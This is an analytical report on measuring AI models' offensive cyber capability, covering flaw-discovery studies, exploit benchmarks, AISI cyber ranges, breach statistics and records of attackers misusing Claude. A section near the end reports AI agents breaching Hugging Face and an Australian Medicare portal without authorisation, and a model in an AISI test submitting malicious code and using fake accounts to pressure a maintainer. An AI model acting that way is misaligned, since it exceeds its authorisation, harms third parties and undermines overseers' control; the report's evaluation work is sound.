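The main contrary evidence comes from curl, a widely used data-transfer program and one of the most heavily audited in the world. Its maintainers had already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and, by Epoch's count, raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch takes this as a sign that AI was already very good at finding flaws before Mythos. However, curl is only one project, and it has unusually few flaws.

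Epoch thinks the model is better at discovery probably because it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. It attributes the fewer false alarms partly to the model's skill at exploitation, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. That skill therefore helps defenders too. Carlini and colleagues might have dismissed the FreeBSD flaw as unexploitable after reading the code, and they learned that it was exploitable only because the model had exploited it. A limit on exploit development would deprive defenders without special access of that check.

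### How serious the flaws were

Later reviews support Epoch on false alarms more than on severity. In April, contractors working for Anthropic agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% of 198 flaws. By late May, reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. Anthropic reports that they found 90.6% of these flaws to be real but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical.

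Help Net Security describes a smaller set of 27 flaws that had received official identifiers. Mythos had rated eight of them critical, but only one kept that rating. The model had overstated the severity of 13 of the 27 and understated that of one. The software's maintainers gave a low score of 2.3 to one flaw that Mythos had rated critical, because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential to exploit it.

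Such conditions are hard to see in source code because they depend on how people set up and run the software. A model's count of critical flaws may therefore greatly overstate how much the model helps attackers. The reviewed flaws were also not a random sample. The security company Echo, which compiled the figures for Help Net Security, thinks the reviewers probably saw the best candidates. More than 21,000 others had not been examined by anyone outside Anthropic.

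### Finding the same flaws with other models

Soon after the April announcement, rival companies tried to find some of the same flaws with models that anyone could use. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or cheap models the piece of code containing the FreeBSD flaw. All eight spotted it, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process). Only one fully worked out a much subtler flaw in OpenBSD.

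But Fort had already isolated the right code, and finding it is a large part of discovery. After a reader's challenge, Fort also gave six models the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. Only one model recognised the fix every time, and three reported a flaw every time. A model that reports a flaw in any code will catch every real one, but it's of little use to someone with a million lines to check.

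Fort accepts that the test doesn't show that small models could find and exploit these flaws from start to finish. He mainly argues that the system around a model, which chooses where to look and checks the results, matters more than the model. Fort's company, AISLE, sells such a system.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the objection that Fort had shown the models where to look. Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and let them try eight times. None of the 80 attempts was completely correct, and only three named the right function as the main problem.

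When Semgrep narrowed the task to the function, the models came closer. In every attempt, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the FreeBSD function and part of how the flaw worked. On the OpenBSD flaw, Opus 4.6 was fully right once in eight attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed it every time. But eight attempts is a small number, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of its roughly thousand OpenBSD runs looked at the right file.

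Vidoc Security got better results from two of the same models, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. It reports reproducing Mythos's findings in FreeBSD, OpenBSD and the cryptography library Botan with a workflow that divided the code into chunks, though it called its overall result mixed. In a later article, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort reports that AISLE's system found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it. Mythos had evidently missed some flaws, but this doesn't show that AISLE's system would have found the one Mythos exploited.

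The results probably conflict largely because the companies organised their searches differently. This is a problem for a threshold based on discovering flaws, because an attacker may search better than the developer's testers did. Fort and Semgrep asked models to recognise and explain flaws, not to build working exploits, so their results provide little evidence about exploit building, where Epoch found Mythos's lead clearest.

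### Making real-system tests repeatable

Anthropic's and OpenAI's searches for new flaws are hard to repeat. The result depends partly on luck and the choice of software, and once a flaw is public, nobody can use it to test discovery again. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a way to still test models on real systems, but under fixed conditions. The challenges use phones, routers, databases and online services, with their normal defences where possible. Irregular plants no flaws and doesn't tell the model where to look.

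Each challenge specifies the system, the goal (such as reading the messages on a phone), and the access, tools and budget the model starts with. The model can take any route, but it succeeds only if it obtains a hidden piece of text that the system reveals when the goal is met. Irregular argues that success is a better sign of danger than a list of flaws, some of which an attacker may be unable to use.

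Nobody knows the solutions to these challenges beforehand, so Irregular has to predict how difficult each one is. It sorts them into bands from Easy to Elite and adjusts the ratings after seeing how models perform. This is somewhat circular, because when a model solves an Elite challenge, either the model is very good or the challenge was easier than predicted. Irregular tries to address this by having experts review solutions and by judging models on the whole suite.

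Partial credit could help locate a model's weak stage. Irregular places markers inside the systems, such as an app with an unusual name on a phone. A browser has no legitimate way to learn that name, so if it appears in the model's work, the model has probably got past a barrier, even if it never reached the goal. A pass-or-fail score would treat that model the same as one that found nothing.

The difficulty of attacking real systems also changes as makers fix flaws and methods that once needed great skill become public. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same snapshot of the benchmark and at the same time. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is a fair measure if Irregular tested both this way. But a fixed pass mark would represent a different level of skill every few months, so a developer using FrontierCyber for a threshold would have to keep resetting it or define it relative to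 an older model.

In an early test, one model combined several new flaws in a phone to reach private information. Some challenges go beyond exploitation and require the model to keep its access after the phone restarts. Irregular has not yet added defenders' alarms that the model must avoid triggering, but describes them as a possible extension.

### What outsiders can check

The most realistic tests tend to have the smallest samples. One working exploit chain against a hardened browser proves that a model can build one, which solving puzzles can't prove. It doesn't show how often the model would succeed or how many other targets it could exploit. A failure is weaker evidence, because the model might have succeeded with a larger budget or better tools. These tests are therefore better at showing that a model has crossed a capability threshold than that it hasn't.

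Companies also choose what to report. Carlini and colleagues picked the two Linux exploits they thought showed the model at its best. They also reported several failures, which makes the account more believable. Still, Help Net Security notes that no independent team has replicated the Firefox test, and IAPS finds that most assessments of such models rely mainly on the developers' own reports.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic withholds details and asks for trust. His complaint about secrecy is reasonable, and the evidence on discovery is mixed. But his denial is only about finding flaws. The case for a jump in exploitation also rests on academic benchmarks that Anthropic helped with but didn't design alone.

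Anthropic has a good reason for some of the secrecy, since over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched in April. Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the withheld reports and exploits, and promised to release the documents within 135 days of reporting the flaws to the software's maker. Once a document is released, anyone can use its fingerprint to check that Anthropic had it in April and hasn't changed it since. But the fingerprint doesn't show how many attempts failed or whether a person helped.

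A company could publish the number of attempts, the total cost, the amount of human help and the defences in place without revealing the flaws themselves. Outsiders could then tell whether Astra's browser exploit chain came from one lucky run among thousands or whether the model can build such chains routinely. If it can, far more attackers could afford them.

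## Tests of whole attacks in simulated networks

Exploit tests end when the exploit works, but a real attacker still has to find the valuable machines, move between them and finish before somebody stops the attack. Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, test whether a model can do this, and whether it can complete dozens of steps without human help.

### How a cyber range works

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built the best-known range, The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four zones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to take over the network.

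The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test how an attacker chooses a victim or gets in. It then has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. The builders planted a chain of flaws, so at least one route is certain to work, as in a capture-the-flag puzzle.

AISI scores each run by the number of steps the model completes. Some steps are harder than others, so a model that completes 16 of 32 may be much less than halfway to a full takeover. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI tells the model only whether it has finished the whole task, not its score.

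The score also depends on what testers tell the model. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai et al., 2026) tests models on eight company-like networks, with 156 machines in total, and offers three levels of help. At the lowest level, the model gets only the address of an entry point. The middle level adds a map of the network, and the highest also lists known flaws and gives hints. More concrete hints raised GPT-5.5's success rate on these networks from 31.7% to 46.3%.

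Test designers also choose whether to give models internet access. AISI used to allow it because real attackers have it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute tightened its controls on access after the July 2026 incident in which test agents acted against real people. Later runs may therefore give models slightly fewer resources.

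### AISI's results in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next-best model, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April. GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that it had completed the range in 2 of 10 runs, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported 3 of 10.

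The institute has also published results for two other ranges. Cooling Tower includes operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. Zero Energy is a company network with much stronger defences.

| Range | Model | Published | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | April | 3 of 10 |
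| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, early version | April | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

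Ten runs are too few to rank models with similar results. The difference between 6 completions and 3 could easily be due to chance, but the increase on Zero Energy is far too large to be.

### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with no deliberately planted attack route. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The models began on a machine connected to the network, with no login details for the network. AISI told them only their goal, which was to gain administrative control of the simulated company's research systems.

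GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

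Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the institute's caveats:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- A mistake in the network's configuration let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines.
- A Windows feature that protects login secrets was off for technical reasons.
- The systems lacked fixes released from September 2026 onwards.
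- The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.

The configuration mistake matters most for choosing a stage because it removed part of the work of getting in. This makes the result better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can break into one from outside. But real networks have mistakes too. When the AI Security Institute let models search a staging copy of its own research platform, it found and fixed several real problems within two weeks.

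AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models are at the Critical level. The results fit one of OpenAI's two routes to that level fairly well, since the models received only a broad goal and devised new techniques against a hardened target. The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which argues that AI progress changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

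Irregular had reached a milder conclusion, that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Both findings can be true, because Irregular's hardest challenges involve individual products, while a network's security also depends on the trust relationships among dozens of systems, which give an attacker more places to look for weaknesses.

GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra completed it in every run that finished. A developer who counted only complete attacks would have had no warning before Astra. Counting intermediate steps might have given some warning, but testers can't easily list those steps in advance when nobody has deliberately built an attack route into the network.

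### What a larger budget buys

AISI limits each run on The Last Ones to 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of the five models they compared were still improving at that limit. They treat a model as having levelled off if, at its current rate, ten times as many tokens would add less than one percentage point (about a third of a step on this range). The oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off, probably because it could get no further. The newer version of Mythos Preview had also levelled off, at a high score.

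Recent models benefit most from a larger budget, as they do on *ExploitGym*. A developer who tests every model with the same small budget to keep scores comparable will therefore understate how fast the danger is growing.

Attackers can run these models cheaply. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run costs roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, but DeepSeek made less progress than Sonnet 4.5, and extra runs would help little if it can't get past a particular step.

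Time is more of a constraint for the testers. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a speaker from the institute says it often gets only a short period with a model before release. AISI had four days in November to test GPT-6.2 Astra. Tests of a slower model, or on a range that needs several days per run, might not fit into such a period.

### Where models get stuck

In Mythos Preview's first results on The Last Ones, the failures probably cluster around a few hard steps well into the attack. Three of its ten runs completed all 32 steps, and the average across all ten was 22, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly further than Opus 4.6 got on average. If every step were equally hard, a model with a 30% chance of finishing would succeed at each step about 96% of the time, and its failed runs would average only about 12 steps.

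It is harder to say what skill those steps require. On Cooling Tower, the early version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that a model can stall either because it lacks the hacking skill for one step or because it can't sustain a long plan.

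Irregular's tests for OpenAI help to separate these explanations, because they cover short tasks in individual skills as well as long scenarios.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attacks, short tasks | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation, short tasks | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection, short tasks | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |

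GPT-5.6 Sol did well on short tasks in both exploitation and network attacks, but succeeded in only 27% of attempts at whole scenarios. In Google's tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all the hard single-skill challenges but none of the whole-attack ones. Planning and recovering from mistakes seem to hold models back at least as much as any single stage. The short tasks may also be easier than the same work inside a long attack.

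Evasion is the exception, since both models failed about half the time even on short tasks. But Astra's success on whole scenarios more than doubled with almost no improvement in evasion. Either being detected seldom hurts a model's results in these scenarios, or Astra's other improvements made up for its weakness at evasion.

Liu and colleagues tested exploitation and movement within a network separately. GPT-5.5 solved 16.1% of tasks that involved attacking web applications from outside and 31.7% of those that began inside a network. These scores suggest that getting in is harder, though the web test may exaggerate the difficulty because models had to find as many flaws as possible, and an attacker may need only one. Hints about the location and type of the flaws doubled the web score to 33.0%, so a good deal of the difficulty was in finding them. Inside the networks, the models often failed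 at long sequences of steps, and their results varied between runs.

The balance may have shifted since June. Newer models score far higher on WebExploitBench, which is made up of the web tasks, though they may have been tested with different settings.

### Whether exploit scores predict range scores

Developers could skip the expensive cyber ranges if the models that wrote the best exploits were always the best at running whole attacks. Four models have results on both *ExploitGym* and The Last Ones.

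| Model | *ExploitGym* tasks solved, of 898 | The Last Ones completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 with a newer version |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 or fewer | 0 of 10 |

The two models that were best at writing exploits were also the only two that completed the range. But among the other models, Opus 4.6 got further through the network than GPT-5.4 despite solving far fewer exploit tasks. GPT-5.4 had refused some of those tasks, so its real lead in exploit skill was probably even larger.

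*ExploitBench* predicts success on The Last Ones even less well. Under the standard set-up, GPT-5.5 could not use any of the 41 browser-engine flaws to run its own code, yet it took over the simulated company three times. Attacking a weakly defended network doesn't require exploits of that quality. A developer who cleared GPT-5.5 because of its *ExploitBench* score would have released a model that could carry out whole attacks on such networks.

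Judging a model by its exploit skill could also overestimate its ability to attack networks with stronger defences. OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on *ExploitBench*, but Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, a hardened network. GPT-6 Astra, which did much better than Sol on OpenAI's newer set of browser flaws, succeeded in every attempt it finished. Exploit skill may well be necessary on a hardened network, but Sol did not have enough of it.

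Puzzle scores are no better as a substitute for range tests. Axios reports that GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on various capture-the-flag tasks. Both models solved nearly all of AISI's longest narrow tasks, even with only 2.5 million tokens, so those tasks reveal little difference between them. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has few ranges.

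In July, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes its results on *ExploitBench*. Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports an overall score of 32.2% for K3, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top US models. NIST calls the results preliminary and based on a small set of benchmarks. A low score on exploit tests is reassuring about attacks that need difficult exploits, but much less so about attacks on poorly protected companies.

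### The missing defenders

The main objection to cyber ranges is that nobody is defending them. AISI acknowledged in April that its own ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

Long attacks give defenders many chances to stop them. To use invented figures, if defenders had a 2% chance of stopping an attack at each of 32 steps, a model that would otherwise always succeed would finish about 52% of its attacks. If the chance were 5%, it would finish about 19%. A model with a perfect score on an undefended range could therefore have a fairly low success rate against an alert company. But the objection has limits, because somebody who attacked a hundred companies with the 5% chance would still take over about 19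 of them.

Real defenders vary widely in how well they respond to intrusions. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* describes mock attacks by CISA's testers on two American organisations. One security team stopped the intrusion within minutes, while the other received alerts but largely let the attack continue. CISA eventually gained full control of both networks, but at the better-defended organisation this was only because the exercise went on as though the attackers had already got in. AISI's older ranges start from the same assumption.

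### Tests with defences and defenders

The machines in Zero Energy ran software that automatically detects and blocks attacks, but no person or AI system responded to warnings. Some of the networks that Liu and colleagues built include similar software and decoy systems that reveal an intruder. Models sometimes altered their attacks to get past the software, but they also fell for decoys and left warning signs.

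Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, compared attacks on the same networks with and without AI defenders that could repair weaknesses, watch for intruders and respond during the attack. On two test networks, of 6 and 30 machines, the AI attacker captured every flag when there was no defender and none against the most effective defence. In a military intelligence scenario, it took over all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. In a company scenario, it took over 45% fewer machines when there was a defender and progressed about a third as fast.

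These effects are large, but the defenders both closed security holes and searched for the intruder, so the comparison doesn't show how much detection contributed. The attacker also had only 60 minutes on the two test networks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on Zero Energy took more than 15 hours, and a defence that works for an hour may fail against a longer attack. Several members of the team work for Alias Robotics and CYBER RANGES, two companies in the field, so they have a commercial interest in the results.

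In the company scenario, a smaller AI model defending the network detected the attacker ten times faster than the leading model did. But it failed to replace login details and locked itself out, and the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender at all. Meta's test for its Cyber 1 threshold counts only complete attacks that set off no standard alerts, so it would exclude an attack like this one even though the company lost control of most of its machines.

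## How attackers get in and how they have used AI

Most cyber ranges give the model a way in, but real attackers have to find their own. Records of past intrusions show which ways they use. These records seldom include failed attacks, so they are better evidence of what works for attackers than of what stops them.

### How intrusions begin

Exploiting software flaws is now the most common way for attackers to get in, according to two large annual datasets. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, from the American telecoms company Verizon, covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. *M-Trends 2026*, from the Google-owned security company Mandiant, draws on more than 500,000 hours of the company's investigations in 2025.

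| Way in | Verizon, breaches | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, ransomware | Mandiant, cloud systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw | 31% | 32% | 27% | 6% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| Phishing (Mandiant: email only) | 16% | 6% | – | 15% |
| Live deception, mostly by phone | 6% | 11% | – | 23% |
| Access from an earlier intruder | – | 10% | 30% | – |
| Guessing passwords by brute force | – | – | 20% | – |

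The columns don't add up to 100% because both companies also record other routes. Exploits are the most common single route in the two general columns, but they account for only about a third of intrusions. Stolen credentials and the two kinds of deception together make up 35% in Verizon's data, slightly more than exploits, and 26% in Mandiant's, somewhat less than exploits.

Verizon's figure for stolen credentials fell from 22% the year before, partly because the company now counts live deception separately. Without that change, the figure would have been 16%. Attackers used stolen credentials at some point in 39% of breaches, so an intrusion that begins with an exploit may well continue with a stolen password.

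How attackers get in depends heavily on the target. On cloud systems, they were almost four times as likely to get in by phoning somebody as by exploiting a flaw. In ransomware cases, the most common route was access that another group had already gained, usually through a compromised website. *M-Trends 2026*, Google's summary of the findings (Kutscher, 2026), reports that the median time between the first break-in and the hand-over to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. An extortion group that can't break into companies can therefore get access from a group that can, so a model that helps with break-ins would help it less than its lack of skill suggests.

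### Who is missing from the data

Mandiant's cases come from organisations that brought in a major incident-response company, most often technology and financial companies. The figures therefore probably describe attacks on large organisations better than attacks on small shops or households. The percentages cover only cases where investigators could identify how the attackers got in.

Verizon's sample is broader because it has almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensic companies. But it includes only successful attacks that somebody noticed and a contributor recorded. This year Verizon also collected much more data in bulk from public extortion and espionage campaigns, and it warns that ransomware may be overrepresented. One campaign exploiting a single flaw can add hundreds of similar cases, so the change in the sample may explain some of the rise in the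 share of exploits, from 20% to 31%.

Neither dataset can show the effect of the models released in 2026. CPO Magazine notes that Verizon's period ended in October 2025 and links the rise in exploitation to slow patching instead. Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to "fundamental human and systemic failures".

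### New flaws and old ones

Attackers don't necessarily need new flaws. CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited had 1,526 entries in February 2026, and Verizon found recent attacks on 991 of them. Nearly half of those 991 were attacked almost every day. Four-fifths of that group were first registered before 2024, so users of the affected software had had about two years to install a fix. However, the list contains only flaws whose exploitation somebody noticed, and activity against a flaw does not show how many break-ins succeeded.

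Organisations are getting slower at installing fixes. In 2025, they fully repaired only 26% of the listed flaws on their systems, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full repair rose from 32 to 43 days. They also had more to repair, with a median of 16 listed flaws per organisation, up from 11. In each of the four years Verizon compared, 60% to 70% of cases were still open a week after detection.

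Attackers do use zero-days, however. Verizon's review of the year reports that attackers exploited 29% of listed flaws before public disclosure. Google counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, according to a SecurityWeek headline. Kutscher estimates that attackers started exploiting flaws an average of seven days before the maker released a fix.

A negative average doesn't mean that attackers exploit most flaws before there is a fix. Suppose, with invented figures, that they start attacking three flaws 70 days before the fix and seven others 20 days after it. The mean is then:

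(3 × −70 + 7 × 20) ÷ 10 = −7 days

But attackers exploit the typical flaw in this example nearly three weeks after users could have protected themselves. Both kinds of exploitation are evidently common, and an average doesn't show the difference between them.

The 29% figure for zero-days is a share of flaws, not of victims, so multiplying it by the 31% of breaches that start with an exploit does not show that zero-days account for about 9% of all breaches. One zero-day in a popular product can affect hundreds of organisations, while another may affect a single embassy.

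The three flaws that Mandiant saw exploited most often in 2025 were all zero-days in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft running on internet-connected servers. At least four groups probably exploited the SAP flaw before the fix came out, and Mandiant tracked six more afterwards. For the Microsoft flaw, the figures were at least two before and three after. A zero-day may therefore do much of its damage after it becomes a known flaw.

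These exploits worked on servers with every available fix installed, so they meet part of the definition of hardened-target exploitation. But a business server that accepts requests from the internet may have fewer barriers than a modern browser. A model could be very useful for attacks like these and still fail the browser tests that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

### What attackers have asked AI to do

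Anthropic has published the most detailed record of AI misuse by attack stage. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They sorted 13,873 observed actions into the categories of MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue.

| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, including disguising malicious code | 84.4% |
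| Developing tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Moving to other machines in a network | 6.5% |

Most of the help came before the attack. Malware development doesn't fit neatly into the stages that company thresholds name, because malware is a tool for use after the break-in, not a flaw or an exploit. Nearly two-thirds of the accounts used Claude to disguise code or files, a form of evasion that attackers can prepare on their own computers before a live operation.

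Anthropic nevertheless presents the study as evidence that attackers are using AI in the later, more complex stages. The trend gives this some support. In the second half of the year, requests to list the accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9% and automated data theft rose by 6.2%, while tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. These changes are fairly small, and moving between machines still made up only 0.7% of observed actions.

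Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score out of 100, based on who the attacker was, how much the model contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. Accounts that used Claude to move through networks averaged 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts, and no other activity predicted a high score so well. Some of this connection is built into the method, because the scoring gives such activities a high weight, but it could also mean that help during a live operation is the most dangerous kind.

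The sample covers only accounts that Anthropic caught misusing its own models, and Guru and colleagues selected those with enough detail to classify. It would not include an attacker running an open model on a private computer. Like Google's 12,000 recorded attempts, the data are better evidence of what attackers wanted from a model than of what helped them.

Verizon compared an earlier version of the same data, covering 793 accounts, with its breach records. Of the methods of getting in that attackers sought help with, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting flaws. Yet phishing's share of breaches had barely changed in several years. Verizon suggests that AI may help weaker groups reach a basic standard of written English without making their emails more successful against organisations. If so, heavy use of a model at one stage of an attack is poor evidence of uplift at that stage.

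Verizon also checked how unusual the requested techniques were. For the median request, 55 known malicious programs or attack tools already used the same technique, and fewer than 2.5% of requests involved a technique with at most one known example. Verizon concludes that AI was mainly making familiar attacks faster and easier to repeat. New tools can still make old methods take less work. Verizon's review of 2025 includes VoidLink, a set of malware tools that an AI agent wrote in six days.

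### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic reported the first documented state-sponsored espionage campaign carried out largely by an AI model. It estimated that its model, Claude, did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The attackers targeted roughly thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing login details or claiming to have discovered secrets that were public information.

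Guru and colleagues later gave this group the maximum risk score of 100. They report that it compromised government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries, and that the AI moved from reconnaissance to data theft, choosing its next steps autonomously. But the group used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more. Its tools included ordinary open-source security-testing software.

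The campaign stood out for how the attackers linked the stages together. A developer who had tested each technique separately could have found little cause for alarm, since other tools already offered many of them. Tests of whole attacks in cyber ranges come closer to measuring the ability to link stages. The errors also show why reliability matters in a long attack, because a model that acts on an invented password wastes time and may reveal the attack.

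The campaign is strong evidence that automating an operation is useful to a capable, state-backed group, but weaker evidence that the model let the group reach targets it otherwise could not have. An espionage agency with enough staff might have broken into the same organisations without the model, though more slowly.

### A criminal zero-day built with AI

Google reported in May 2026 that a criminal group had used AI to build a working zero-day exploit, the first such case it had identified. The exploit got past the second login check in a popular open-source program for managing computer systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). The group planned to use it against many victims, but mistakes in implementing the exploit probably interfered. Google reported the flaw to the software's maker, which has since released a fix.

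The evidence that AI was involved is indirect. SiliconANGLE calls the case confirmed, but Google describes the exploit as one "we believe was developed with AI" (quoted in Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit*). Google thinks it unlikely that the group used Claude Mythos. If Google is right, restricting the most capable model would not have prevented the attempt.

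The case supports the worry that AI will give criminals new exploits, but it also shows why an exploit may not be enough. The group had a working exploit and still seems to have failed at the operation. The flaw affected only the second login check, so an attacker would normally still have needed a password, and the exploit made stolen credentials more useful instead of replacing them.

### Agents acting without authority

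The clearest case of AI using new flaws in a real break-in came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. No criminals were involved, and nobody had asked the models to attack the company. The direct harm was unauthorised access to its systems.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said its direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

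In a July test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

The Hugging Face models needed skill at finding and exploiting flaws, whereas Mythos 5 tried to manipulate a person. A threshold based on exploit development would cover the ability to exploit flaws but not the ability to manipulate people. All three incidents caused far less harm than the amounts in company thresholds, but they matter for the timing of safeguards, because a model can do this kind of damage during testing, before anyone has decided whether to release it.

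### Common harm and extreme harm

One reading of the incident data is that most harm comes from attacks that need no exploit against a hardened target, so a release threshold should depend mainly on whether a model lets attackers run more operations. Another is that rare attacks using powerful exploits cause the worst losses, and that data from a period when such exploits were expensive can't show what would happen if they became cheap.

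The entry figures support the first reading, since about two-thirds of intrusions start without an exploit, and many of the exploits attackers use are for old flaws. What attackers do after getting in also strongly affects the size of the loss. Insurance Journal (2026) describes a study by the insurance broker Willis of 5,500 cyber claims from 95 countries. Data breaches were the most common claims, but ransomware caused the most severe losses, mainly through lost productivity and long business interruptions. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now deliberately attack backups and the systems needed for recovery. A model that helped them do this could increase the harm without affecting how often attackers get in.

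But counting intrusions gives a small theft the same weight as an attack that closes factories, and losses vary widely. SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon Business study finds median breach costs have nearly doubled since 2019* describes an analysis of about 70,000 American insurance claims, of which roughly 38,000 led to a payment. The median loss rose from $61,000 in 2019 to $110,000 in 2024. HIPAA Journal reports that more than half of the paid claims exceeded $83,000, a tenth reached at least $920,000, and 2.5% exceeded $5 million.

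By these figures, the top 2.5% of claims, about 950, must have cost more than $4.75 billion in total. Fewer than 19,000 claims were for $83,000 or less, so together those cost less than $1.6 billion. The top 2.5% therefore cost at least three times as much as the cheapest half or so. A threshold designed around the typical intrusion would leave out much of the total cost.

However, extreme losses do not require powerful exploits, and the insurance figures do not separate losses by how attackers got in. Verizon's review of 2025 puts the damage from a ransomware attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover at £1.9 billion, after production stopped for five weeks, but does not identify how the attackers entered. Attacks on suppliers are a better test because one break-in can affect many customers. Paubox's *Verizon's Breach Impact Study finds high liability costs in healthcare* (2026) reports that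 incidents involving software suppliers and other third parties made up about 2% of the claims and cost more than twice the average. If they cost only slightly more than twice the average, they account for 4% to 5% of insured losses, even though the worst exceeded $100 million.

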